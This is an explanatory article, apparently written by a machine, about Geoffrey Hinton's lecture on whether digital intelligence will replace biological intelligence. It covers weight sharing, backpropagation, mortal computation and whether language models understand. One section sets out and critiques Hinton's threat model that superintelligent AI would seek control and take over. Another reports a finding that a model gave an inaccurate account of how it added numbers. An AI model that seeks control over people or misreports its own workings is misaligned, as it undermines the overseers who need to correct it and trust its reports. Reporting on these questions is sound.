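# Geoffrey Hinton's lecture "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?"

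## How Hinton changed his mind and came to give the lecture

"Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" is a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist. He gave it at the University of Toronto on 27 October 2023 and at Oxford on 19 February 2024, and has given versions of it since. He argues that neural networks on digital computers learn better than brains do, that they already understand language, and that they will probably become much more intelligent than people, who may then lose control of them.

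Hinton received a PhD in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh in 1978 and spent most of his career at Toronto, working on neural networks through decades when few others thought they were worth pursuing. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he worked at Google until 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

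### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely like nerve cells, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal from the layer below by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Each connection has its own weight, and the weights store whatever the network has learned.

Hinton's favourite illustration is a network that decides whether a picture shows a bird. He explained it in an interview at the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023, transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a yes or a no. A first-layer unit might have large positive weights on one column of pixels and large negative weights on the column beside it. This unit detects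 edges, because it responds only where a bright strip meets a dark one. A second-layer unit might respond to two edges meeting at a sharp angle, possibly a beak. Another might respond to a ring of edges, which Hinton says could be an eye or a knob on a fridge. A third-layer unit that responds to a beak and an eye in the right positions detects something like a bird's head.

Setting such weights by hand is hopeless for any network large enough to be useful. Hinton, one of the few people to have tried, recalls in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024) that he rigged up a three-button mouse to lower, read out and raise the weights of a small network, and found it really difficult. So training starts from random weights instead. The network receives a picture of a bird and outputs 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The next step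 is to work out which way to nudge each weight to raise the output to 0.501.

The answer to that question, for all the weights together, is the gradient. If E is the network's error and w is one weight, the gradient contains the number ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as w increases. Training repeatedly replaces w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size, over many examples. In his Turing Lecture, transcribed in W3C's *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton describes a very slow way to find out which changes help, which is to change one weight a little, see whether the network does better, and move on to the next. With a trillion weights, that takes a trillion trial runs for one small improvement across all of them. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. It sends the gap between the output and the right answer back through the layers,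 working out for every unit whether more or less activity would have helped, and from that how each weight should change. Several groups discovered the procedure. By Hinton's account, his own group's special contribution in the 1980s was to show that it makes networks develop good internal features.

A large language model applies the same procedure to text. It takes in a stretch of writing and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The error is large when the actual next word got a low probability, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it. Hinton's group built a toy version in 1985, with 112 training examples. Hinton estimated that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023 and which he cited repeatedly that year, has about a trillion connections, though OpenAI had not published a figure.

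### Forty-nine years out of fifty

For 49 of the 50 years he worked on neural networks, Hinton thought they were "kind of wimpy attempts to mimic the brain" (*We may be history*, The Spectator, 2023). He took the brain to be the better learner, so he thought the way to improve a network was to make it more like a brain. He also expected that whatever improved the models would give a clue to how brains work. His low opinion of the models was common. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that most researchers found them mildly interesting at best, and Hinton himself recalled that they "just couldn't do anything better than a child could". He also looked for ways the brain might use backpropagation, his favourite learning procedure, and his university page lists a 2007 talk called *How to do backpropagation in a brain*. By May 2023 he thought the brain probably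 didn't use it.

Hinton says an engineering project changed his mind. At the beginning of 2023 he was trying to get analog computers to run large language models on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages, and no two devices behave quite alike, so each one has to learn its own weights, which are of no use on any other. Hinton calls this mortal computation. While considering the benefits of analog hardware, he came to see the advantage of digital hardware. Digital copies of a network are exactly alike, so they can learn from different data and pool the results, which brains can't do. He told Thompson that he had spent 50 years assuming that more brain-like meant better, and now saw that digital computation "has something the brain can never have". He tells the story the same way in a later podcast, quoted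 in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*.

The other reasons he has given concern what the new models could do. Google's large language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he told The Spectator shocked him. He also asked ChatGPT, on a whim, to explain a joke of his own, the one-line reply "Fox News is an oxy moron", which he had sent to Fox News. According to Rothman, ChatGPT first answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When Hinton pointed to the space before "moron", it answered that the sentence implied the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

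GPT-4 impressed Hinton by solving a puzzle about house painting. Some of his rooms are white, some blue and some yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants all the rooms white in two years. GPT-4's solution was to paint the blue rooms yellow. This is odd, since white paint would also do, but it works, and finding it takes some grasp of what fading is. Hinton was also struck by how much knowledge GPT-4 held for its size. At EmTech he estimated that it had perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as one person, stored in about a trillion connections, while a brain has 100 trillion. He suggested that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's.

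The jokes and the puzzle are single cases that impressed Hinton. They are evidence of how capable the models had become, but not of whether brains or digital networks learn better. The point about copies does bear on that question, but it had been true for as long as digital networks had existed, and engineers were already training large models on many machines at once. He plausibly needed both kinds of evidence, because an advantage in principle is easy to ignore until the systems that have it can do much, as they could by early 2023. Press accounts often describe this as a single moment. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, ties the "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4, which came out some weeks after the date Hinton himself gives.

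Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns, and many reports have repeated this, but he gave several reasons: he was 75 and finding technical work harder; he wanted to praise Google's record, which would sound more credible from outside; and anyone who works for a company censors himself a little, even if the company never asks. "I didn't just leave in order to talk about the dangers of AI," he told Thompson a year later, though that was one of the reasons. People who shared his fears, including the Toronto computer scientist Roger Grosse, had been urging him to go public since about March. From May, he was free to give the lecture.

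### From Cambridge to Hobart

Hinton had already made most of the argument at EmTech, two days after the news. He described how copies of an AI model can pool what they learn and how AI systems could come to seek more control, and he suggested that humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He gave the first version of the lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023, under the title "Two Paths to Intelligence". Two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, organised it with the Department of Engineering.

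The abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) is nearly word for word the one that Toronto printed five months later, with a few differences. In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton promised to describe a learning algorithm for analog hardware, a promise missing from the Toronto version. The Cambridge abstract also ends with the prediction that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people, and does not mention anyone taking control. Between the two lectures, on 10 July, he used the Cambridge title again for a keynote to computational linguists in Toronto. The abstract for that talk, in Hinton's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), opens with the history of neural language models and whether they understand what they are saying.

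The October lecture combined these two strands and added the question of control. The University of Toronto's Department of Computer Science and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society hosted it, in partnership with the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Cosmic Future Initiative of the university's Faculty of Arts & Science. In the abstract, which appears in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Visionary Thinkers*, Hinton now calls digital models "immortal". He ends by warning that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to.

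Hinton spent little of the lecture on that warning. He spoke for 56 minutes, according to the recording's chapter timings in Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?* He spent about eleven minutes on the two ways of computing, then almost thirty on language models, with ten on whether they understand and twenty on how the first one worked. He spent seven and a half minutes on controlling a superintelligence and the last six on whether digital systems have subjective experience.

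Hinton then took questions for 52 minutes. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023) records some of them. Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate in computer science, argued with Hinton about whether ChatGPT truly understands, and remained undecided because he thought the answer depended on the definition. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel wondered whether future AIs might find people interesting enough to take their side. She pointed out that people can be worth talking to without being the smarter party, as long as they know something the other doesn't. That might lead a superintelligence to keep people around, but it is hardly a reason to leave them in charge. Hinton guessed that evening that the machines "will take over", and added that he hoped he was wrong.

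Hinton also gave the talk at MIT. The MIT abstract for *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* is the same as Toronto's except for an added paragraph break. The MIT talk is probably the Arthur Miller Lecture on Science and Ethics in his list of recordings, which dates from December 2023 and runs a little over an hour.

At Oxford, Hinton gave the Romanes Lecture, the university's annual public lecture. William Gladstone gave the first one in 1892. Hinton began by promising a "genuine public lecture", according to Cherwell's *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks*. He spoke for 36 minutes, compared with 56 in Toronto. He explained the basics, said why he thinks the models understand, and spent more of his time on nearer-term harms. *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA* (Lofthouse, 2024) lists fake voices and videos, job losses, mass surveillance, autonomous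 weapons, cybercrime, deliberate pandemics and discrimination before it mentions AI takeover. The press reports do not mention subjective experience, the last topic in Toronto.

The order of topics probably changed too. In Toronto, Hinton began with digital and analog computing. A blog post, *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024), includes an overview slide from a version that began with the rivalry between symbolic and neural approaches, moved on to understanding and the threats from AI, and ended with the digital–analog difference "and why this difference is so scary". That order fits accounts of the Oxford lecture, though the post doesn't name the venue.

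Listeners in Oxford took away slightly different conclusions. The Financial Times columnist heard Hinton answer the title's question "almost certainly, yes", while Lofthouse heard that digital intelligence may replace biological intelligence. According to the University of Oxford's own report, *Romanes Lecture*, Hinton said that digital intelligence "does not evolve", but in his abstracts he writes that it *did not* evolve. The tense matters because, by Gardels's account, he warned in the same lecture that competing superintelligences would go through a survival of the fittest.

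He kept the title for a keynote at the Vector Institute's Remarkable 2024 event and for the Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture in Bristol on 2 June 2025, but by then the emphasis had shifted. The new abstract, in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, starts with the toy language model of 1985 and describes its descendants as the best available model of how people understand language. It no longer mentions analog computers, where his change of mind began. It still lists immortality and the pooling of knowledge as two advantages of the "alien beings" now being built, and it ends with an attack on companies for developing them to maximise short-term profit.

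Hinton gave a public lecture in Hobart, "AI and Our Future", which Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises under the date 8 January 2026. Aliens then appeared in the title of his talk at MIT on 26 May 2026, which addressed the question in MIT's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). In an undated abstract for another MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton sets out to explain why the public isn't more scared. He writes mostly about people who deny that language models understand or experience anything, and promises a new way of framing how humans might coexist with a superintelligence.

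### The argument, step by step

The outline below follows the Toronto abstract. Steps 5 and 7 are missing from that abstract and come from the talks and interviews.

1. Digital hardware can run exactly the same network on many machines, so its weights outlive any one of them. What a brain or an analog device has learned dies with it. (Engineering)
2. Identical digital copies can learn from different data and average their weight changes. People can only teach one another, which is slow. (Engineering)
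3. Backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. (Engineering)
4. Large-scale digital computation is therefore probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. (Engineering, plus a claim about how brains learn)
5. Large language models already understand what they are saying. (Minds)
6. Digital intelligence may therefore soon be much more intelligent than people. (Forecast)
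7. A system that can set its own subgoals will tend to seek control, since control helps with almost any goal. (Minds)
8. If a superintelligence wanted control, people could probably not stop it. (Forecast)

Conclusion: digital intelligence will probably take over from biological intelligence, unless someone finds out how to build it so that it never wants to. (Forecast)

One could accept the first four steps and still reject the sixth, because absorbing more knowledge than any person does not obviously make a system more intelligent than one. A library, for example, holds more knowledge than any person but is not more intelligent. Step 5 has to connect knowledge to intelligence, which may be why Hinton gave language models half of his time in Toronto. The abstract covers only what would happen *if* a superintelligence wanted control, so step 7 has to give a reason to expect that it would.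 Without that reason, step 8 warns about something that might never happen.

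## Why copies that share weights might learn better than brains

Steps 1 to 4 of the argument rely on the fact that two digital machines with the same weights compute the same outputs from the same inputs. Each weight is a stored number, say 0.37, and any machine that multiplies 0.37 by 2 gets 0.74.

This exactness uses a lot of energy. Digital circuits have to drive their transistors hard enough that every signal is clearly a 0 or a 1, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 16 × 16 = 256 operations on single bits. Hinton cited roughly that figure in a lecture at Queen's University, according to a Stellar Moments summary dated 29 January 2026. In an analog circuit, a single component can do the multiplication, because a voltage V across a conductance G produces a current of G × V. Where the wires from many such components join, the currents add up to Σ GᵢVᵢ, which is the weighted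 sum that a unit in a neural network computes, with the conductances as the weights.

Hinton puts the power use of a large digital system at about a megawatt, roughly 33,000 times the brain's 30 watts. A brain uses about 60 billion joules over a lifetime of two billion seconds, and a megawatt system uses that much in 17 hours. The comparison is a bit unfair to the digital system, which may be serving thousands of people at once, but the gap is still large. In October 2023, Hinton told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that digital intelligence was probably the better form but "couldn't evolve because it's so energy-intensive", so people had to build it. He also tried to run language models on analog hardware, but told Joel Hellermark on the podcast Strange Loop, "I never made it work".

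### Weights that fit one device

Analog components vary, so one meant to have a conductance of 0.37 might have 0.35 on one chip and 0.40 on the next. A learning procedure that works around these differences, or exploits them, ends up with weights that suit only the chip it ran on. Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" for this in *The forward-forward algorithm* (2022). *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes a passage in which he says that such a computation "dies with the hardware".

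Kleiner, a philosopher and mathematician, formally defines a computation as immortal if it can be built by combining operations from a fixed reference set, such as a processor's instruction set. Any machine that offers those operations can run it. A mortal computation is any computation for which no such set exists. Kleiner acknowledges that this defines mortal computation only by what it is not. He sees two ways to read Hinton, and the difference matters to him because he is arguing about consciousness. A mortal computation may be an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or it may use physical properties that no standard model of computation captures.

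Hinton's argument depends only on the first, weaker reading, since it assumes only that nobody can take the weights out of one brain and use them in another. On this reading, mortality is a matter of degree. Weights copied between two nearly identical analog chips would work approximately, and engineers could also train a network digitally and then write its weights into analog hardware, accepting some error. Hinton is contrasting two extremes, and brains are certainly at the mortal end, since no two have the same neurons.

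### Teaching by imitation

A mortal learner can still pass on what it knows through distillation. The teacher produces outputs, and the student adjusts its own weights until it would produce the same ones. Hinton describes human conversation in the same way. He says a sentence, and the listener works out how to change their brain so that they might have said it. The two brains can be wired completely differently.

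The drawback is that each output carries little information. Hinton puts a sentence at about 100 bits, or roughly 6 bits a word, and a reader sees only the words the writer chose. Digital models can share more, because a teacher network can show a student its whole list of probabilities for what comes next, perhaps 32,000 of them. If the teacher gives option i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training lowers −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the two lists agree. Even tiny probabilities help the student learn. A network shown a BMW will give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one, and a student that copies both numbers learns that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

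Distillation can produce a student that is better than its teacher, an advantage that Hinton's description of education as "slow and painful" leaves out. On Strange Loop he described training a network to recognise handwritten digits when half of the labels were wrong and stayed wrong each time the network saw the example. The trained network made errors on 5% of digits or fewer. Hinton compares it to a student who decides that half of what an adviser says is rubbish. The result makes sense if the wrong labels are scattered. Half of the pictures of a 7 are labelled correctly, while the other half are spread over nine wrong labels, so the best overall guess is still 7.

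### Averaging the weight changes

Digital copies have a second way to pass on knowledge. Suppose K copies of a network start with identical weights and each reads different data. Copy k works out its own gradient, g_k, and then all of them make the same change:

w ← w − η · (1/K) · Σ g_k

Suppose two copies of a model share a weight w = 2.0 and use a step size η = 0.1. The first copy's data give a gradient of 4, which on its own would lower the weight to 1.6. The second copy's data give a gradient of −1, which would raise it to 2.1. The average gradient is 1.5, so both copies move to 1.85. They remain identical, and the new weight reflects both sets of data, though each copy processed only one. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says the copies change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants", and calls this very democratic.

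At Queen's, Hinton gave the example of a thousand students who each take a different course. If they could keep averaging their weights, they would all know all thousand courses after a few years.

The copies have to match closely. For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each hidden unit is rectified, meaning that it passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into 0. The input weights and the output weights are both (1, −1), so the network's output equals x. If x = 3, the hidden units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3 − 0 = 3. If x = −3, they give 0 and 3, and the output is 0 − 3 = −3.

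Swapping the two hidden units gives the twin, which has input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1) and also computes x for every input. Averaging the two networks gives input weights (0, 0) and output weights (0, 0), because the average of 1 and −1 is 0. The averaged network outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks compute x.

Here, swapping the units back before averaging would fix the problem. In large networks trained from different random starts, it may be very hard to find which units correspond, if any do. So digital copies also have to start from the same weights, a starting point that two brains don't have in common. The copies then have to stay close together, which is why Hinton describes them as doing "a tiny bit of learning" before they share again.

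### Thousands, millions and billions

Copies that share weights can exchange far more information than people can by talking. With a trillion weights at 16 bits each, one full exchange carries 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is 160 billion times the 100 bits in a sentence. Hinton usually uses a more cautious estimate of about a trillion bits per exchange, which is still ten billion times as much as a sentence. Someone speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to convey 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

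But the number of bits a copy sends doesn't measure how much it has learned. Suppose a copy reads a million words before sharing. At 6 bits a word, that is about 6 million bits, and the copy can't have learned much more than that about the world from the text. It then sends 16 trillion bits, over two million times as many. It would have sent just as many if it had read a single sentence, or the same text as another copy.

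The copies could have sent each other the text they learned from, which is far smaller than the weight changes. Sharing weights saves each copy the work of learning from text that the others have already processed. A person who receives a library still has to read the books, but a copy that receives an averaged weight change has, in effect, already read them. The advantage is therefore better measured by the study time saved than by bandwidth.

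Hinton's multipliers seem inconsistent partly because they refer to different things. In the lecture's abstract, "thousands of times" refers to how much more a chatbot can learn than one person. He has given other figures for this knowledge gap. Fortune quoted him in May 2023 as saying "hundreds of times more", and at the CBMM panel that October he said 10,000 times. The "millions of times" in the abstract that the University of Bristol printed in 2025 and the "billions of times" at Queen's refer instead to how efficiently copies share information. None of these figures is a measurement, but they illustrate the point about bits. If copies share information a billion times more efficiently but end up knowing only thousands of times more, most of the extra bandwidth isn't turning into knowledge.

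### Is this more than one model with more data?

In the simplest case, copies that share gradients learn nothing that a single network couldn't learn from the same data. If each copy reads the same amount and they share after every step, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of the average error over all their data. A single network that read all the data before each step would make exactly the same change.

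Using many copies shortens training. If one machine would need 10,000 years to read the training data, 10,000 machines might need about one year. This speedup has limits, because each copy's gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. Averaging K independent estimates reduces the noise only by a factor of √K, so 100 copies reduce it tenfold. Once the noise is small, adding copies barely improves each step.

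Communication is another limit. Sending 1.6 × 10¹³ bits over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, which is a long wait after every small step. Engineers training across distant sites can let each copy take many steps before averaging, but then the copies drift apart, and the average is no longer exactly what one network would have learned. The further they drift, the more they resemble the mismatched twins above.

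Still, a brain can't run faster or live several lives in parallel, so Hinton's basic point holds. A digital learner can have far more experience than a person could fit into a lifetime. Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech who sat on the CBMM panel with Hinton, accepted that machines have this "unfair" advantage. He added that learning what causes what takes experiments, which a model that only reads text doesn't perform. Hinton would probably agree in part, since he told his Toronto audience that networks could learn much faster "if they manipulated the physical world" (Sorensen, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton talks “responsible AI” at a packed Convocation Hall event*).

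People also pool knowledge by specialising and writing things down. The people at a university already know the material of the thousand courses between them, but no single person does. Having one person or system know it all helps most when a problem needs two distant subjects. As an example, Hinton told the panel about asking GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb. It answered that both involve a chain reaction, since a hotter heap makes heat faster. He expects a system that knows 10,000 times as much as a person to find many such analogies that people miss.

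### Does backpropagation beat the brain?

Besides copying, Hinton's case rests on backpropagation, which he says scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Passing an error back through a unit requires knowing which weights the unit used and how steeply its output was rising with its input. A digital machine has exact values for both, but nobody has them for an analog chip full of unknown quirks.

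Testing one weight at a time requires no model of the hardware, but it is far too slow. Changing all the weights at random together takes only one trial, but that trial shows only whether a trillion changes combined made things better or worse. Hinton tried to improve on these methods with his forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, so no error has to travel back through hardware that nobody has modelled. He found it somewhat slower than backpropagation, and it generalised slightly less well on several of the small problems he tried.

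The claim about *known* procedures looks right, but the inference from them to brains is much weaker. A brain evidently learns with its 100 trillion connections, so it must have some procedure that scales, and nobody knows what it is. Hinton acknowledges this. He told Hellermark that he believes the brain gets gradients somehow, and that he would still be working on the question of how. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the brain's method "might let you learn faster" than backpropagation.

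Hinton's positive evidence is the estimate he gave at EmTech, which implies that GPT-4 has 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person. But this counts only the sort of knowledge found in text, and a brain also uses its connections to see, walk and catch things. Hinton himself gave Mounk a good reason to doubt the comparison. The biggest models have about a trillion connections and trillions of examples, so they must fit a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections. A person has around 50,000 connections for every second of life. With so many connections and so little experience, a brain never needed to store much knowledge per connection, and a procedure that wastes connections to get more out of each experience would suit it well.

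### Learning from a few examples, and learning on the job

The most obvious objection to Hinton is that if brains are short of experience, they should be better at using it. A child, for example, learns to speak without needing trillions of words. At the CBMM panel, Hinton replied that people had been making the wrong comparison, between an MIT undergraduate and a network that starts out knowing nothing. When the undergraduate and a trained language model are given the same *new* task, he said, "there's not nearly so much difference". The undergraduate learns quickly because of what she already knows, and a model can have rich prior knowledge too.

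This is a fair answer about new tasks, but it leaves open how efficiently the undergraduate and the model acquired their prior knowledge. By the age of 20, the undergraduate has lived for about 630 million seconds, and she acquired hers in that time, with whatever help evolution gave her. The model needed trillions of examples, so the brain still seems to acquire prior knowledge much more efficiently.

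The reply has a second problem. When a language model learns a task from a few examples in a conversation, its weights don't change. It uses the examples as part of its input, and the learning is gone once they are no longer there. So the quick learning Hinton cites against the objection is a different process from the weight changes that copies can average.

Brains keep learning as they are used, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between training runs, however many people use it. Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a podcast in which Doug Burger talks with two AI researchers, contrasts language models with the brain's "continuously learning architecture". Hinton told The Spectator in 2023 that when one agent learns something, "all the others know it instantly", and he imagined a doctor who had seen 100 million patients. That describes copies in training,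 but if a chatbot in use is shown a case of a rare disease, the other copies don't learn to recognise it unless somebody collects the case and trains on it.

Hinton thinks current models lack what he calls fast weights, which are temporary changes to connections on many timescales. If someone unexpectedly says "cucumber" to you, you will be better at hearing the word through noise five minutes later, and he argues that the memory must be stored in briefly altered connections. Models lack fast weights because today's hardware gets its efficiency from running many different cases through the same weights at once. If each case changed the weights in its own way, the cases could no longer share them. So the use of identical weights, which makes it easy for digital copies to pool what they learn, also partly prevents them from adapting to each case right away. Hinton expects fast weights to arrive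 when people use conductances as weights, which would mean going back towards analog hardware.

Hinton has a better answer to the worry that copies will run out of new data to read. A program such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, generates its own data. One network judges positions and another suggests moves. The program then plays out what would follow and corrects the networks where the result contradicts their initial output. Hinton told Mounk that mathematics is a similarly closed system, and that language models can generate training data by reasoning through their beliefs and finding the inconsistencies. This works best where there is a way to check the answer. In the example of the patient with the rare disease, someone still has to find out what happened to the patient.

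Alexander Ororbia, a computer scientist, and Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, see more promise in mortal computation. *Mortal Computation* (2023) builds a research programme on Hinton's term. It starts from the fact that an organism has to keep itself going, and treats perception, learning and natural selection as parts of that task. Its mathematics comes from Friston's free energy principle, which holds that a system that persists acts as though it were keeping its sensory inputs unsurprising. Ororbia and Friston want this work to guide the design of brain-like chips and even of systems that contain living neural tissue. Such a machine might well learn continually and use little energy, as animals do. But it would have to learn everything itself or be taught, because its weights would not work in another machine.

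## Whether language models understand, and why they might seek control

Hinton says language models do much more than store text. If they only stored it, as a library does, it would matter little that they know more than any person. His main evidence is a network he built in 1985, which was small enough for him to see what it had learned.

### Two family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes the network. Hinton drew up two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. A fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person, as in "Colin has-mother Victoria". The two trees contain 104 facts, which use twelve relationships such as father and niece. The network received the first two terms of a fact and had to supply the third, much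 as a language model predicts the next word.

The inputs carried no information about what anybody was like. Each of the 24 people had one input unit, and so did each of the 12 relationships, so entering "Colin" and "has-aunt" meant switching on two units. The 24 person units fed into only six units in the next layer, which forced the network to describe everybody with six numbers. The relationships had six units of their own. Above these came a layer of 12 units, another of six, and 24 output units, again one per person. Hinton trained the network by backpropagation, with 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts. (Some later accounts give 112 training examples, but the paper gives 100.)

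After training, one of the six person units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with medium activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the six encoded the first person's sex, probably because it never helps predict the answer, since a person's aunt is female whether that person is male or female. One of the relationship units did encode the sex of the answer.

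The network can use such features to work out who Colin's aunts are. Colin is English and belongs to the youngest generation, and an aunt is a woman one generation up, so the answer must be an English woman of the middle generation. That leaves three candidates, and the network still has to rule out Victoria, who is Colin's mother. Hinton calls rules of this kind micro-inferences. Each one helps the network work out many facts, including facts it has never seen.

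Hinton tested this on the four facts he had held back, training the network twice from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. The better-known paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), reports only that the network got all four right. With 24 people to choose from, seven correct answers out of eight is far better than chance. But four facts is a very small test, and the network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training.

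The result is still informative because simple association would have favored the wrong answers. In training, the person in a held-back fact had appeared with other answers but never with the right one, so the network had to use something like generation and family branch instead.

### From family trees to chatbots

In 1986 Hinton defined a feature by the set of people who activate a unit in the network, which let him avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" what "old" means. At Oxford in 2024, according to the Financial Times, he said, "I am making a very strong claim that these models do understand."

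Hinton's argument draws on two theories of meaning, which he sets out in the abstract that the University of Bristol printed. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, and in the other, it consists of how the word relates to other words in sentences. The 1985 network combined the two theories by learning the features of each word through predicting other words. It stored no sentences but could complete ones it had not seen. Hinton regards large language models as its descendants, with far more features and many more layers.

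In the family trees, "Colin" always means the same person, but in ordinary language a word like "bank" can mean two quite different things, as the 1986 paper noted. At Queen's, Hinton compared words to thousand-dimensional Lego blocks that can change shape to fit their neighbours. A model adjusts the features of "bank" layer by layer to suit the surrounding words, until the features fit either money or rivers. Hinton thinks that understanding a sentence means finding shapes for all its words that fit together, and that people do the same.

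Hinton claims both that the models understand and that they do so in much the same way as people. The family trees example supports the first claim by showing that a network trained to predict can learn features that capture the structure of its subject. It is little evidence for the second, because nobody compared the network's internal workings with a person's.

Chatbots also make things up, which many people take as a sign that they don't understand what they are saying. Hinton replies that people do this too, which psychologists call confabulation. His example is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about meetings with President Nixon without knowing that tapes existed. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes, he found that Dean had described meetings that never took place and attributed some remarks to the wrong people. Dean was trying to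 tell the truth, but Hinton says he was reconstructing plausible events from the strengths of his neural connections, as a chatbot does.

This works as a defence, because if confabulation ruled out understanding, people wouldn't understand anything either. But it hardly shows that the two kinds of error are alike. Dean had been at the White House and got the gist right, whereas a chatbot may invent a court case or a scientific paper entirely.

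### Chomsky and the "statistical trick"

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors attacked the whole approach in the New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), calling ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Their three main arguments are that a child learns grammar from very little data thanks to an inborn system that a machine lacks, that language models can learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and that the models describe and predict but can't explain. Someone who predicts that an apple will fall may be right, but someone who understands why it falls can also say that it would *not* have fallen without gravity.

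They also guessed that a model might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. At Queen's, Hinton discussed a similar pair of sentences, "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please", and said that chatbots handle the difference perfectly. He thinks Chomsky's school studied the wrong thing. He compares asking why no human language has a certain construction to asking why no car has five wheels, when the main thing to understand about a car is why pressing the accelerator makes it go faster.

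That reply is too hasty about impossible languages. If models learn them as easily as English, they differ from people in a way that counts against Hinton's second claim, though the essay offers no experiment showing that they do. The difference wouldn't count against his first claim, because someone who could also learn a language no child could learn might still understand English perfectly well.

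Others call the models a statistical trick, or "stochastic parrots" that repeat likely strings of words. Hinton called that view "deeply wrong" in an interview for the University of Edinburgh. In Hobart, according to Stellar Moments, he said that a trick doesn't quite explain how the models can answer any question. His own network is a better answer to that view, because it only predicted the third term, yet had to learn about generations to predict well. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" describes how it is trained, but not what it learned in order to predict.

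Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have since found similar steps in large models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a model worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. It first activated features for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is the kind of inference Hinton saw in 1985. But they also found that when asked how it had added two numbers, the model described the method taught in schools, although it had used a different one. Hinton doubts that such research can go very far. He told Thompson in 2024 that an answer may depend on 600,000 weak regularities at once, in which case it has no simple explanation.

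Mathematics provides stronger evidence against the parrot view. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they can't have copied those proofs from their training text. A proof also shows what could not be the case, whereas Chomsky and his co-authors had written that such programs were "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". One can still argue that understanding requires a body, or experience of what the words refer to. But that objection is narrower, and it is little reason to worry less about control, because a system that can work out a long plan is no safer for lacking understanding in that sense.

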